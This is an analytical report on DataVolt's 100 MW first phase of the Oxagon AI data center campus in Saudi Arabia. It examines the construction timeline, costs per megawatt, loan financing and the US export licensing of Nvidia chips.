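Sterling and Wilson has the older connection to DataVolt, having signed a memorandum with it on building data centers in September 2023, according to Projects Today's *Sterling and Wilson, DataVolt signs MoU to build data centres* (2023). On its website, Sterling and Wilson offers to handle every stage from structural work to final testing.

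In October 2026 Sterling & Wilson and the Egyptian company Hassan Allam Construction won a Humain data center contract that is separate from the Oxagon one. The contract, worth about $200 million, covers the first 16.2 MW of Humain's project with Center3 in Riyadh. The award shows that one of Humain's other ventures trusts Sterling & Wilson, but it is weak evidence of who won the Oxagon contract.

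The January bids may not have been for the building now under construction. MEED Projects lists the work at a net value of $10 billion, with completion in December 2028, which suggests a project much larger than a 100 MW building that costs about $1 billion. DataVolt may have divided the work into smaller contracts after Humain joined, or asked for new bids.

Both companies announced that construction had started, so someone is working on the site, possibly the unnamed winner or a smaller firm that DataVolt hired to prepare the ground. Neither company appears to have reported a finished foundation, a frame or the arrival of major equipment. Three months into the work, a project on Nanda's schedule should have foundations well under way.

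### Whether 13 months is realistic

Comparisons of build times can easily mislead because companies measure them between different start and end points. Nanda gave the 13-month target on 7 September 2026, a week after the announced start of construction. He did not specify whether "complete" meant a finished building or one with working chips inside.

xAI's first large data center, in Memphis, is the best-known example of fast construction. The company had chips running there 122 days after work began in 2024, but it started with an empty factory that already had walls and a roof. A better comparison is the campus that the developer Crusoe built in Abilene, Texas, for Oracle and OpenAI. Crusoe began construction in June 2024, the first racks of chips arrived about a year later, and the first two buildings were in service by the end of September 2025.

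| Project | Size | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataVolt, Oxagon | 100 MW | Start of construction, 31 August 2026 | "Complete", early October 2027 | 13 months (target) |
| Crusoe, Abilene | About 200 MW | Start of construction, June 2024 | First buildings in service, September 2025 | About 15 months |
| Humain and Center3, Riyadh | 16.2 MW of IT load | Probably contract award, October 2026 | Completion of the first phase | 16 months (planned) |
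| xAI, Memphis | 100,000 chips, or roughly 150 MW | Conversion of an existing factory, 2024 | Chips running | 4 months |

Abilene shows that 13 months is not absurd for a new building. If DataVolt matched Crusoe's 15 months, it would finish a campus half the size of Crusoe's first two buildings around the end of November 2027. But Crusoe was building in a country with many experienced data center crews and had committed customers early on.

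The Riyadh project is a less encouraging comparison. One of the bidders for Oxagon has agreed to build less than a sixth of the 100 MW there in 16 months, in a city with plenty of workers and suppliers. Contractors can build several halls at once, so 100 MW need not take six times as long, but it's hard to see why it would take less than 16 months on a remote coast. Sixteen months from the start of construction would be the end of December 2027. If the 16 months start only when the contractor wins the main contract, and that happens in January 2027, the building would be finished in May 2028.

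Limits on working hours also make the schedule harder to meet. Saudi law shortens the working day for Muslim employees during Ramadan, which falls in February and March 2027, when crews should be enclosing the building. From mid-June to mid-September, the government bans outdoor work in the early afternoon. Contractors plan for both, but a 13-month schedule leaves little time to recover from other problems.

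DataVolt could plausibly open one hall by the end of 2027, especially if it ordered the electrical equipment before the groundbreaking. Finishing all 100 MW by October looks unlikely. Neom's 2028 date is much more realistic, and completion in the second half of that year would not be surprising.

### Visible signs of delay

Outsiders can check much of the early progress from satellite images. Free images cover the site every few days and are sharp enough to show a large building, but not individual chillers. On Nanda's schedule, most of the frame should be up by February 2027 and the roof finished by about April. If the ground is still bare in February, the project will miss its October date.

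From spring onward, the equipment outside the building is a better sign of progress than the walls. Higher-resolution commercial satellite images should show transformers, generators and long rows of coolers in place by early summer. A finished shell with empty concrete bases beside it would suggest that DataVolt ordered late or that a supplier has fallen behind schedule.

Contract news could give an earlier warning of delay. A finish in the second half of 2028 becomes more likely if DataVolt has not named a main contractor by March 2027, or if it invites new bids. Larsen & Toubro, which is listed on India's stock exchanges, normally announces large orders, sometimes without naming the customer. A change in wording from "100 MW" to "the first hall" would also matter, because DataVolt could then announce an opening on time with only a small part of the capacity ready.

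## What the campus costs and who pays

DataVolt expects the first 100 MW to cost around $1 billion, or $10 million per megawatt. At that rate, the first phase would cost $3.6 billion and the whole campus $15 billion. Tenants would probably spend two to three times as much on chips. Banks will have to lend most of the money for the buildings, and they normally want signed tenants first. By early December 2026, DataVolt had announced only a preliminary agreement with one tenant.

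### What the $5 billion covers

The $5 billion from the 2025 agreement could not pay for the campus's full 1.5 GW, because it would come to only $3.3 million per megawatt. Spread over the 360 MW first phase, it comes to $13.9 million per megawatt, near the top of the normal range.

That is also $1.4 billion more than the first phase would cost at DataVolt's current rate. The difference may have been for overruns, interest during construction, or some solar panels and batteries. If the $5 billion is the same money as DataVolt's nationwide pledge, it also has to cover the company's Riyadh data center, which Data Centre Solutions described as part of a "$5 billion investment in the Kingdom". That would leave about $4.3 billion for Oxagon, or $12 million per megawatt of the first phase.

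MEED Projects lists two costs for the campus in the same entry, a "net value" of $10 billion and a project value of $15 billion, and doesn't explain the difference. The higher figure is probably the better estimate because it works out to exactly $10 million per megawatt. The lower one works out to $6.7 million per megawatt and may cover only part of the construction work.

### What other data centers cost

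The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal uses a global benchmark of $11 million to $14 million per megawatt of IT load, which covers the building and its electrical and cooling equipment but not the computers. Its *Financing Saudi Arabia's Data Center Build-Out* (2026) suggests that cheap labor and power could put Saudi projects near the bottom of that range.

The closest match for Oxagon is a 100 MW data center that Humain plans in Riyadh. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimates the design and construction contract at $1 billion, the same as DataVolt's figure. Humain has awarded the Saudi contractor Al Moammar Information Systems a 250 MW contract worth more than 8.77 billion riyals ($2.3 billion), according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

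Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl formed a $27 billion joint venture for Hyperion, a 2 GW campus in Louisiana (Werlé, Hamady and colleagues, *AI Data Centers*, Boston Consulting Group, 2025). DataVolt's site in Tashkent, Uzbekistan, is much smaller, with 12 MW of capacity and $150 million of funding (CairoScene, *Saudi DataVolt Secures $150 Million for Uzbekistan Data Centre*, 2026).

| Project | Reported value | Capacity | Per megawatt |
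|---|---|---|---|
| Humain, 250 MW contract (Nexithon Technologies) | $2.3 billion | 250 MW | $9.4 million |
| DataVolt, first 100 MW at Oxagon (Martin) | $1 billion | 100 MW | $10 million |
| Humain, Riyadh (MEED) | $1 billion | 100 MW | $10 million |
| Ezditek, Riyadh (Data Center Dynamics) | $700 million | 64 MW | $10.9 million |
| DataVolt, Tashkent (CairoScene) | $150 million | 12 MW | $12.5 million |
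| Meta and Blue Owl, Louisiana (Werlé and colleagues) | $27 billion | 2 GW | $13.5 million |

These figures are not strictly comparable, because a full project budget includes land, interest and the owner's staff, which a construction contract leaves out. The $150 million for Tashkent may also be only part of that site's cost.

DataVolt's 44 MW project in eastern Riyadh seems more likely to cost about $15 million per megawatt than $11.4 million. Alvarez & Marsal describe an "approximately $500 million" facility and say banks will fund about three-quarters of the cost. The lower figure assumes that $500 million is the total cost. But "facility" is also the banking term for a loan, and the news headline they cite refers to a $500 million financing. A $500 million loan covering three-quarters of the cost implies a total of $667 million, which is almost exactly the value of the contract DataVolt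 signed in 2025.

That would make $10 million per megawatt at Oxagon look optimistic, since Riyadh has more workers and suppliers. A larger building should cost less per megawatt, but DataVolt also wants to build unusually fast and without Chinese equipment, which both tend to raise costs. If the 100 MW is the site's total supply, a PUE of 1.3 would leave only 77 MW for the computers, and $1 billion would come to $13 million per megawatt of IT load. A cautious budget for the first 100 MW would be $1.2 billion or more.

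### The full cost with chips

None of the Oxagon cost figures is high enough to include chips for the corresponding capacity. The Saudi government's national target implies $43 million per megawatt, which probably does include chips. At that rate, $5 billion would build and equip only about 115 MW.

Subtracting $10 million per megawatt for the building leaves about $33 million for chips, servers and networking. Humain estimates that 84 MW would hold about 27,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). At that density, the first 100 MW at Oxagon would hold about 32,000, so $33 million per megawatt works out to a little over $100,000 for each GPU and its share of the other equipment.

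The deal between OpenAI and the chipmaker AMD gives a lower estimate. Werlé and colleagues report that supplying up to 6 GW should bring AMD more than $100 billion, or about $17 million per megawatt. This probably understates the full equipment cost because it excludes what OpenAI buys from other suppliers.

| | First 100 MW | First phase, 360 MW | Full campus, 1.5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, power and cooling | $1 billion | $3.6 billion | $15 billion |
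| Chips and other computing equipment | $1.7 to $3.3 billion | $6 to $12 billion | $25 to $50 billion |
| Total | $2.7 to $4.3 billion | $9.6 to $15.6 billion | $40 to $65 billion |

A loan that Humain signed in November 2026 allows a rough check of the range above. It provides up to $293 million for GPUs and their deployment, covering about 25 MW, or $11.7 million per megawatt. Lenders rarely finance the full cost, so if the loan covers between half and three-quarters of it, the equipment costs $16 million to $23 million per megawatt, in the lower half of the range.

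These totals also leave out power plants and count the chips only once. A tenant that replaces its chips every five years would buy three sets during a 15-year lease. Most of the money spent on the campus will therefore go to chipmakers, and DataVolt will have to raise only a small part of it.

### How project finance works

DataVolt wants non-recourse loans, according to MENA Startup Digest's *DataVolt Expects Financing for Saudi AI Data Centres Within Six Months*. Lenders would rely mainly on each data center's revenue for repayment. If the Oxagon data center failed, they could take over the building and its contracts, but they could not normally claim DataVolt's other assets. Such loans are standard for power and water plants, and Nanda arranged them at ACWA Power.

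The owners first set up a separate company to hold the land lease and sign all the contracts. They then fund it with equity, their own money, which takes the first losses. Alvarez & Marsal assume loans cover 50% to 75% of the cost of Saudi data centers. At 75%, the first 100 MW would need $250 million of equity and $750 million of debt.

The developer then signs a tenant with good credit, and the lease becomes the main security for the loan. The tenant agrees to pay for a fixed amount of capacity for years, whether or not it uses that capacity, and to compensate the developer if it leaves early. It pays separately for electricity. The banks usually get the right to collect the rent themselves and to replace the developer if it defaults. Their risk therefore depends more on the tenant's ability to pay than on the data center market.

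Alvarez & Marsal recommends that developers sign one strong tenant for 60% to 80% of the opening capacity, for at least seven years, before approaching lenders. The firm advises companies on raising debt, so it benefits when developers think financing is complicated. Greenberg Traurig similarly says the first big customers often shape a project's financing.

The project next needs a construction contract with a fixed price and completion date. If the contractor finishes late, it pays damages, ideally enough to cover the loan payments and lost rent. The banks will also want proof that the site will have its power connection on time.

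After financial close, the company can draw on the loan as the work advances. It usually pays interest during construction and starts repaying the principal once tenants move in. When the building has been full for a year or two, the company can often replace the loan with a cheaper one because the construction risk has gone.

### Whether the rent would repay the loans

DataVolt has not published its rents or loan terms, so the figures in this example are illustrative. If the first 100 MW costs $1 billion and banks lend the company $750 million at 7.5% interest, repaid in equal annual installments over 15 years, it would owe about $85 million a year. In this example, tenants pay $130 a month for each kilowatt they reserve, plus their electricity, and staff, maintenance, insurance and land cost $25 million a year.

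A full building would earn 100,000 kilowatts × $130 × 12 months = $156 million a year. After running costs, $131 million would remain, or 1.54 times the loan payment. Bankers call this the debt service coverage ratio, and they often want at least 1.3 for a project like this.

| Case | Cash after running costs | Loan payment | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, $130 rent, 7.5% interest | $131 million | $85 million | 1.54 |
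| Full, 10% interest | $131 million | $99 million | 1.33 |
| 82% full | $103 million | $85 million | 1.21 |
| Full, $100 rent | $95 million | $85 million | 1.12 |
| 50% full | $53 million | $85 million | 0.62 |

The company would need to rent out about 71 MW to cover its debt payments to the banks, and 87 MW to have 1.3 times the cash those payments require. Nebius's preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW would not be enough, even if it became a firm lease for the full 50 MW. At that level, the owners would have to contribute $32 million a year to avoid default.

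Occupancy affects the campus's finances much more than interest does. Losing a 10 MW tenant costs almost $16 million a year, about as much as a three-percentage-point rise in the interest rate.

Low rents would reduce revenue as much as empty halls would. Werlé and colleagues list leasing costs up to 50% below the global average among the Middle East's attractions. That benefits tenants, but a full building at Oxagon charging half the assumed rent would earn no more than a half-empty one charging the full amount.

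Short leases are a less obvious problem. If the main tenant left after seven years, the company would still owe about $500 million of its original $750 million loan, and the banks would depend on the developer to find another tenant for a seven-year-old building. The banks may therefore lend less or require faster repayment. Repaying the whole loan in seven years would take about $142 million a year, which is more than the building earns after running costs, even when full.

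If the building were full, the owners would keep $46 million a year on an investment of $250 million, a return of 18%. If 82 MW were rented, they would keep $18 million, or 7%. MCIT advertises expected returns of 16% to 20% on AI data centers. At Oxagon, a return in that range would require the building to be nearly full from the start.

The owners would also pay for most cost overruns, because banks don't usually increase a loan to cover them. If the building cost $1.2 billion, the owners would have to invest $450 million. If it opened six months late, the company would lose up to $78 million in rent and still owe about $28 million in interest.

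### What is known about the funding

In August 2026, Nanda expected to secure financing within six months for all of DataVolt's data centers under construction in Saudi Arabia. In September he said financing for the first 100 MW at Oxagon was close, but DataVolt does not appear to have named a lender or an amount since.

A loan described as "close" may still be several months away. A headline cited by Alvarez & Marsal described DataVolt's Riyadh loan as close in June, but in August the firm still described the loan as expected. The Riyadh project is also much easier to finance, because Humain, which is majority-owned by the state's investment fund, has agreed to take 36 of its 44 MW (82%). Oxagon's only announced tenant is Nebius, for at most half the space. MENA Startup Digest notes that non-recourse loans are harder to arrange for data centers with several customers than for those with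 one large technology company.

Humain could solve this problem by renting the other half of the building. It is a co-developer at Oxagon, but neither company has announced that Humain will also be a tenant. A lease from Humain would probably satisfy the banks, although it would be another form of state support.

The two companies have not disclosed how they will divide the equity. In its August release, NEOM credits DataVolt with expertise in "financing", which suggests that DataVolt leads on the loans. If each company paid half of the $250 million, Humain's share would be $125 million, less than 5% of the $2.6 billion in cash that Aramco is paying into Humain in 2026. Vision Invest should also be able to provide $125 million, so the equity for this first building is not the main obstacle.

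In the meantime, the owners are probably paying for the work on site themselves, perhaps with a short-term loan from a bank that knows Vision Invest. Paying this way becomes much harder when the big bills for electrical and cooling equipment arrive.

### State loans and other support

Infra, the National Infrastructure Fund, is the government's main lender for AI data centers. In January 2026 it agreed on a non-binding framework to provide Humain with up to $1.2 billion in financing for up to 250 MW of capacity, according to Arab News' *PIF-backed Humain secures up to $1.2bn to expand AI infrastructure* (2026).

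Ten months later, on 9 November, Infra and Humain announced the first binding loans, two agreements worth up to $667 million, as reported in TradeArabia's *Infra, Humain ink $667m financing deals for Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). One is the GPU loan of up to $293 million, and the other provides up to $373 million for substations, power lines and grid connections that could serve up to 1 GW of computing. Neither company has disclosed the interest rate, the length of the loans or how much Humain has drawn.

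Nothing announced so far links either loan to Oxagon. Nexithon Technologies argues that Infra is relying more on Humain's shareholders than on signed customers for repayment. If so, the loans are weak evidence of how a lender would judge Oxagon on its own, though they may leave Humain more of its own cash to spend there.

DataVolt could apply to Infra directly. The fund's published criteria, as Nexithon Technologies describes them, include:

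- at least 10 MW of IT load in a designated AI data center hub
- open access to subsea cables and the national fiber network
- a target PUE of 1.4 or better
- at least half of the capacity under contract, or in advanced negotiation, at financial close

The last of these could matter a great deal. The Nebius agreement for up to 50 MW might narrowly meet it but would probably not satisfy an ordinary bank. It is unclear whether Oxagon counts as a designated hub, since it is a Neom site outside the government's main land program.

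Saudi Arabia's Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT) promises to decide on construction finance within four months of receiving a complete application. It also offers incentives that it negotiates deal by deal, with approval in four weeks. If DataVolt applied when it broke ground, it should have an answer by the end of December 2026. Neither side appears to have announced an application.

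The ministry also waives customs duty on GPUs for qualifying projects. The waiver would help tenants more than DataVolt. It may be worth less than it sounds, because Saudi Arabia already lets in many kinds of computer equipment duty-free under a World Trade Organization agreement.

### DataVolt's record

Besides its plans at Oxagon, DataVolt has announced projects in at least four countries, including Saudi Arabia, where the site is in Riyadh. It does not appear to have opened a data center in any of these countries by early December 2026, although one in Tashkent was due to open around then.

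| Project | What DataVolt announced | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tashkent, Uzbekistan | 12 MW | $150 million secured by June 2026; due to open in late 2026 |
| East Riyadh | 44 MW on a site of 55,000 square meters | Land lease signed in February 2025; Humain to take 36 MW; loan expected |
| Oxagon | 1.5 GW | 100 MW under construction |
| Dhaka, Bangladesh | A data center | No construction announced |
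| United States | $20 billion of data centers and energy projects | No opening announced |

The White House announced DataVolt's American plan in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Riyadh. The plan is four times the size of the $5 billion commitment at Oxagon and would be a huge undertaking for a company with about 175 staff.

The two smaller projects are better evidence of what DataVolt can do. In Riyadh, the company signed its land lease the week after the Oxagon agreement, according to Zawya, and later found a tenant for most of the building. It was still arranging the loan about 18 months later. In Tashkent, it raised money for a modest building in a country where few international data center companies operate. If that site opens on time, DataVolt can show lenders a working building, though one less than an eighth the size of the first 100 MW at Oxagon.

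### The case for lending

Nanda told Martin that "the world is out of compute capacity for the next 10 years". He expects any bubble to be in the valuations of AI startups, not in data centers. He has an obvious interest in saying so. Startup valuations and demand for data centers are also linked, because startups with high valuations rent a lot of computing.

But large investors have backed a similar view with money. In August 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that none of the six financing companies he had called turned down his proposal for a $500 billion AI infrastructure fund, according to *AI infrastructure rises from niche to global asset class* (Khan, 2026). Saudi Arabia has attracted some of this capital. AirTrunk, a data center company owned by Blackstone and a Canadian pension fund, agreed to work with Humain on an initial investment of about $3 billion, according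 to Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh's Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025).

Nanda's experience at ACWA is an advantage, and Vision Invest helped start that company, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia bets on exporting computing, AI to the world* (2026). Many of the banks that lend to Gulf power plants will already know Nanda and Vision Invest.

The comparison with power plants has limits, though. A Gulf power plant typically sells everything it produces to one state-backed buyer for 20 years or more, and its technology changes slowly. DataVolt's tenants may sign for seven to 15 years, and their chips could need more cooling than the building can provide before the first lease ends. Nanda knows how to borrow against a strong contract, but he still has to secure one for Oxagon.

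Saudi banks could easily finance the first building. They have lent 3.4 trillion riyals (about $900 billion) to the private sector, and $750 million is less than 0.1% of that.

### The case for caution

Chip shares lost a quarter of their value in October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). The fall affects tenants such as Nebius, which raise money from investors to buy chips, but it does not directly affect DataVolt, which is a private company. When its share price falls, an AI cloud provider has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount, and may delay a new site or lease 20 MW instead of 50.

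Lenders may also charge more. The Bank of England warned in late November that AI borrowing was adding to financial risks, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). Even before the autumn, the bonds for Meta's Hyperion campus yielded 6.58%, despite an A+ credit rating and one of the world's richest companies as the tenant. A new developer with Nebius as its main customer should expect to pay more than that, so the 7.5% in the example above may be too low.

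Saudi public money is also tighter. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that Humain was turning to outside investors as the kingdom reined in spending. Aramco's cash has since eased the pressure on Humain, but DataVolt still has to compete for financing with other Saudi projects. Alvarez & Marsal expects $100 billion to $150 billion of these projects to approach the same banks.

Building too much is also a risk. Alshehri and colleagues compare the boom in AI investment to a "gold rush" and warn that data centers could stand idle. They recommend planning cautiously for about 1 GW of national capacity by 2030, which is less than the Oxagon campus alone would provide, although their highest scenario exceeds 4 GW.

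DataVolt will probably get the loan for the first 100 MW, but later or on harder terms than Nanda's September comments suggested. The loan is small for Saudi banks, and the state has several ways to help. The banks will most likely wait for a binding lease with Nebius and a second tenant, or ask the owners to put in more than 25%. If the banks refused to lend at all, Humain could in principle pay for the whole building with about 40% of Aramco's cash, but that would leave less for its own larger projects in Riyadh.

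The rest of the campus is much harder to finance. At $10 million per megawatt and 75% debt, 1.5 GW would need about $11 billion of loans. In Alvarez & Marsal's base case, all Saudi data centers together borrow $3.5 billion to $7 billion by 2030. The owners would also need $3.75 billion of equity, which is probably more than DataVolt could raise from its parent at once. Developers in this position usually refinance a finished building, or sell a stake in it, to fund the next one. DataVolt can do that only if the first building fills up, so one slow early year of leasing could delay every later phase.

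## Getting American AI chips into Saudi Arabia

Tenants at Oxagon will need US permission for nearly every AI chip they install, because the United States controls exports of the fastest chips to Saudi Arabia. The first 100 MW would hold roughly 31,000 to 47,000 recent chips from Nvidia, the dominant supplier. The largest publicly known approval for a Saudi buyer covers 35,000 chips and belongs to Humain, which has already assigned about half of them to another project. The US will probably license enough chips for the first building, but filling the whole campus would take 13 to 20 times as many chips as Humain's approval covers.

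### Which chips need a license and who applies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need a license. It rates them by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The controls cover data center chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance density is also high enough, according to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*. Each GPU in Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 systems performs about 15,000 trillion four-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 60,000, more than 12 times the higher threshold.

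The controls would also apply to chips from Nvidia's competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that Humain has a $10 billion deal with AMD for 500 MW of computing and a partnership with Qualcomm for 200 MW. AMD and Qualcomm are both American companies, and any chip fast enough to interest an AI developer in 2027 will almost certainly exceed the limit. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, but US law still applies because the factories use American technology.

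The seller, which could be Nvidia or a company that builds servers around its chips, usually applies for the license. The application names the buyer, the final user and the destination. At Oxagon the buyer will often be a tenant, probably Nebius at first, and DataVolt may appear only as the operator of the building. A license for Humain would not normally cover chips that Nebius buys. Being Dutch doesn't exempt Nebius, because the requirement depends on where the chips are going as well as on who owns them.

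### License conditions and how the US checks them

The Commerce Department made Humain's approval conditional on strict security and reporting requirements, but it does not appear to have published them. They may resemble its rules for other buyers. The conditions in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which covers certain chips for China, include checks on customers and screening of remote users. Licenses also commonly forbid the buyer to resell or move the chips without permission.

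A data center operator can also seek approval in advance. Since October 2024, BIS has let operators in some countries qualify as "validated end users" by meeting standards for physical security and cybersecurity, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. Suppliers can then ship to them without a separate license for each order. This would suit an operator that plans to add chips for years, but DataVolt does not appear to have announced an application.

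US officials can visit a site and count the chips, although BIS has few officers abroad. Nvidia also plans to make AI cloud providers outside the US verify where their chips are. It has given no start date, and researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) say the check is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to show that a chip has left Oxagon for China, but it doesn't show who is using the chip over the internet, which is the harder problem for a campus that plans to sell all its computing abroad.

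### How many chips the campus would hold

This estimate assumes that the campus figures refer to IT load, that storage and networking use 15% of the power, and that each rack holds 72 GPUs. Each 100 MW would therefore leave 85,000 kilowatts for GPU racks. That would power about 47,000 GPUs in GB300 racks at 130 kilowatts each (85,000 ÷ 130 × 72), or about 31,000 in Vera Rubin racks at 200 kilowatts each. The third row of the table uses the density of Humain's 84 MW plan.

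| Basis | Power per GPU, with its share of other equipment | First 100 MW | First phase, 360 MW | Full campus, 1.5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 2.1 kW | 47,000 | 169,000 | 710,000 |
| Vera Rubin | 3.3 kW | 31,000 | 110,000 | 460,000 |
| Humain's 84 MW plan | 3.1 kW | 32,000 | 116,000 | 480,000 |

If 100 MW is instead the site's total supply, a PUE of 1.3 would cut the range for the first building to between 24,000 and 36,000 chips. Tenants could install a mix of chip generations, but the lower end of the range is the better guess because most will probably want Vera Rubin or newer.

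### What Saudi buyers have approval for

In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized exports of up to 35,000 GB300 chips to both Humain and the Emirati company G42, according to Hancock (2026) in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*. This is usually read as up to 35,000 chips for each company. If Humain sent its whole share to Oxagon, the chips would roughly fill the first 100 MW there, but it has other plans for them.

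| Plan | GPUs | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Humain's first cluster, with xAI (TechAfrica News) | About 18,000 | Saudi Arabia |
| Humain's October 2026 plan with Nvidia (Hancock) | About 27,000 | Saudi Arabia, sites not named |
| Amazon's cloud business, AWS, with Humain (TechAfrica News) | Up to 150,000 | Riyadh |
| Humain's overall plan with Nvidia (Middle East AI News) | Up to 600,000 | Saudi Arabia and the US |

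The xAI cluster (TechAfrica News, 2025) and the October plan together need 45,000 GPUs, 10,000 more than the approval covers. Humain may have further approvals that it has not announced, expect to get them, or be relying on customers to obtain their own. Alternatively, the approval could cover as many as 70,000 GPUs, because Nvidia also uses "GB300" for a module that contains two GPUs, though press reports generally treat the approved figure of 35,000 as a count of single GPUs.

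The October plan includes 50 MW for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). This deal is probably separate from the Nebius agreement for up to 50 MW at Oxagon, which made the news on the same day, because Nebius is Dutch.

Newer chips may use up an approval faster. Commerce expressed Humain's limit as the "equivalent" of 35,000 GB300s, which suggests faster chips count for more. A Vera Rubin GPU has more than twice the processing performance of a GB300, so the same approval might cover only about 15,000 of them. Filling the first 100 MW with Vera Rubin would then take about twice Humain's approval.

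The full campus would hold about as many GPUs as Humain plans to deploy in Saudi Arabia and the US combined. Nvidia first announced Humain's plan as several hundred thousand GPUs in Saudi Arabia over five years, with up to 500 MW of capacity. Six months later, the two companies raised the figure to as many as 600,000 over three years but added sites in the US, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. The number for Saudi Arabia alone may therefore not have grown.

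### US policy from the signing to December 2026

When Neom and DataVolt signed their agreement in February 2025, the US had a much stricter policy on chip exports. The Biden administration had published the AI Diffusion Rule a month earlier, in its last week in office. The rule required a license to export the most advanced chips to almost anywhere in the world, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026).

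Through 2027, the rule also capped the computing power that most countries could import at the equivalent of about 50,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. That is about 13,000 GB300s, less than half of what the first 100 MW could hold. A Saudi company that wanted more could have applied to become a "national" validated end user, a status described in JD Supra's summary of the rule. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of these requirements.

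The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, so exporters never had to comply with it. The announcement left them unsure which earlier requirements still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters still needed licenses to supply companies with Chinese headquarters, even outside China. Humain's approval in November 2025 shows that the government was still deciding on large shipments to Saudi Arabia case by case.

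That approval came a day after the two governments signed an agreement on AI during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington. The White House described it as a memorandum of understanding that would give Saudi Arabia access to American systems while protecting US technology. The governments did not announce how many chips the kingdom could buy, Martin reported, and Nanda declined to discuss the terms. The agreement is good evidence that the administration wants to sell chips, but it does not appear to guarantee anyone a license.

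The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has since gained easier access to American chips than Saudi Arabia. On 10 July 2026, BIS moved it into a group of close partners and let approved organizations there receive advanced chips without a license, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the approved organizations include Amazon, Apple and xAI. The only commercial Emirati companies on the list are G42 and its subsidiary Core42, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE*. Others can apply.

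This puts Oxagon at a disadvantage with American tenants. Amazon can fill a building in Abu Dhabi with AI chips without waiting for a license, but it needs one to send the same chips to Saudi Arabia. Nebius would gain less from choosing the UAE because it would still need approval there.

The current rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule and introduced controls on data centers that rent computing to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster, it also restored the earlier license requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Saudi Arabia has long been in D:4, which covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology.

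In early December, the latest news item on BIS's home page was the July change for the UAE. Saudi Arabia does not appear to have received a similar change, so exporters still need a license for each buyer there.

### The case for approving the chips

The Trump administration's main argument is that the US gains influence when other countries build on American technology. BIS (2026) restated this when it released the November rule, describing the US as "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology". David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, argued in 2025 that turning away Gulf buyers would push them toward Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

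One reply is that China could not have replaced American chips at this scale. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for customers in China. Chinese output has probably grown since, which weakens this reply. But a tenant such as Nebius, whose customers expect Nvidia's software, would be more likely to build elsewhere than to fill Oxagon with Huawei chips.

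The other argument for allowing the exports is investment in the US. When the Commerce Department explained its decision on the UAE, it cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the US and the UAE's help against Iran, Freifeld reported. Saudi Arabia can make a similar case, since the crown prince raised the kingdom's investment pledge to nearly $1 trillion in November 2025. DataVolt's plan to invest $20 billion in the US probably serves the same purpose. Critics can reasonably answer that such pledges often go unfulfilled, while the chips are hard to get back once shipped.

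### The case against

Smuggling is the oldest objection. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with data centers in Southeast Asia, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. He acknowledged chip smuggling to China in testimony to Congress, according to AFP's *Nvidia chief admits chip smuggling to China* (2026). John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, wants Congress to add chip controls to the annual defense bill, Hancock reported.

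Smuggling seems a fairly small risk at Oxagon. AI racks are heavy and need liquid cooling, and inspectors would notice if hundreds disappeared from a single building. Humain and its state owners would also risk losing all their future chips. Diversion is more likely before the chips arrive, while resellers and shippers are handling them.

For years, renting computing over the internet was a much easier route for Chinese companies. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing cloud computing was not an export, so data centers could legally sell access to customers who could not buy the chips, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, called this "a real tool to sidestep" the controls, Tang reported. Lawler's bill to close the gap has passed the House.

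The November rule closes much of this gap. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that a data center will give companies headquartered in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP. A GB300 GPU counts for 60,000 TPP, so the limit is 200 GPUs, or fewer than three racks. If a data center starts serving such customers later, its owner or operator needs a license then. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

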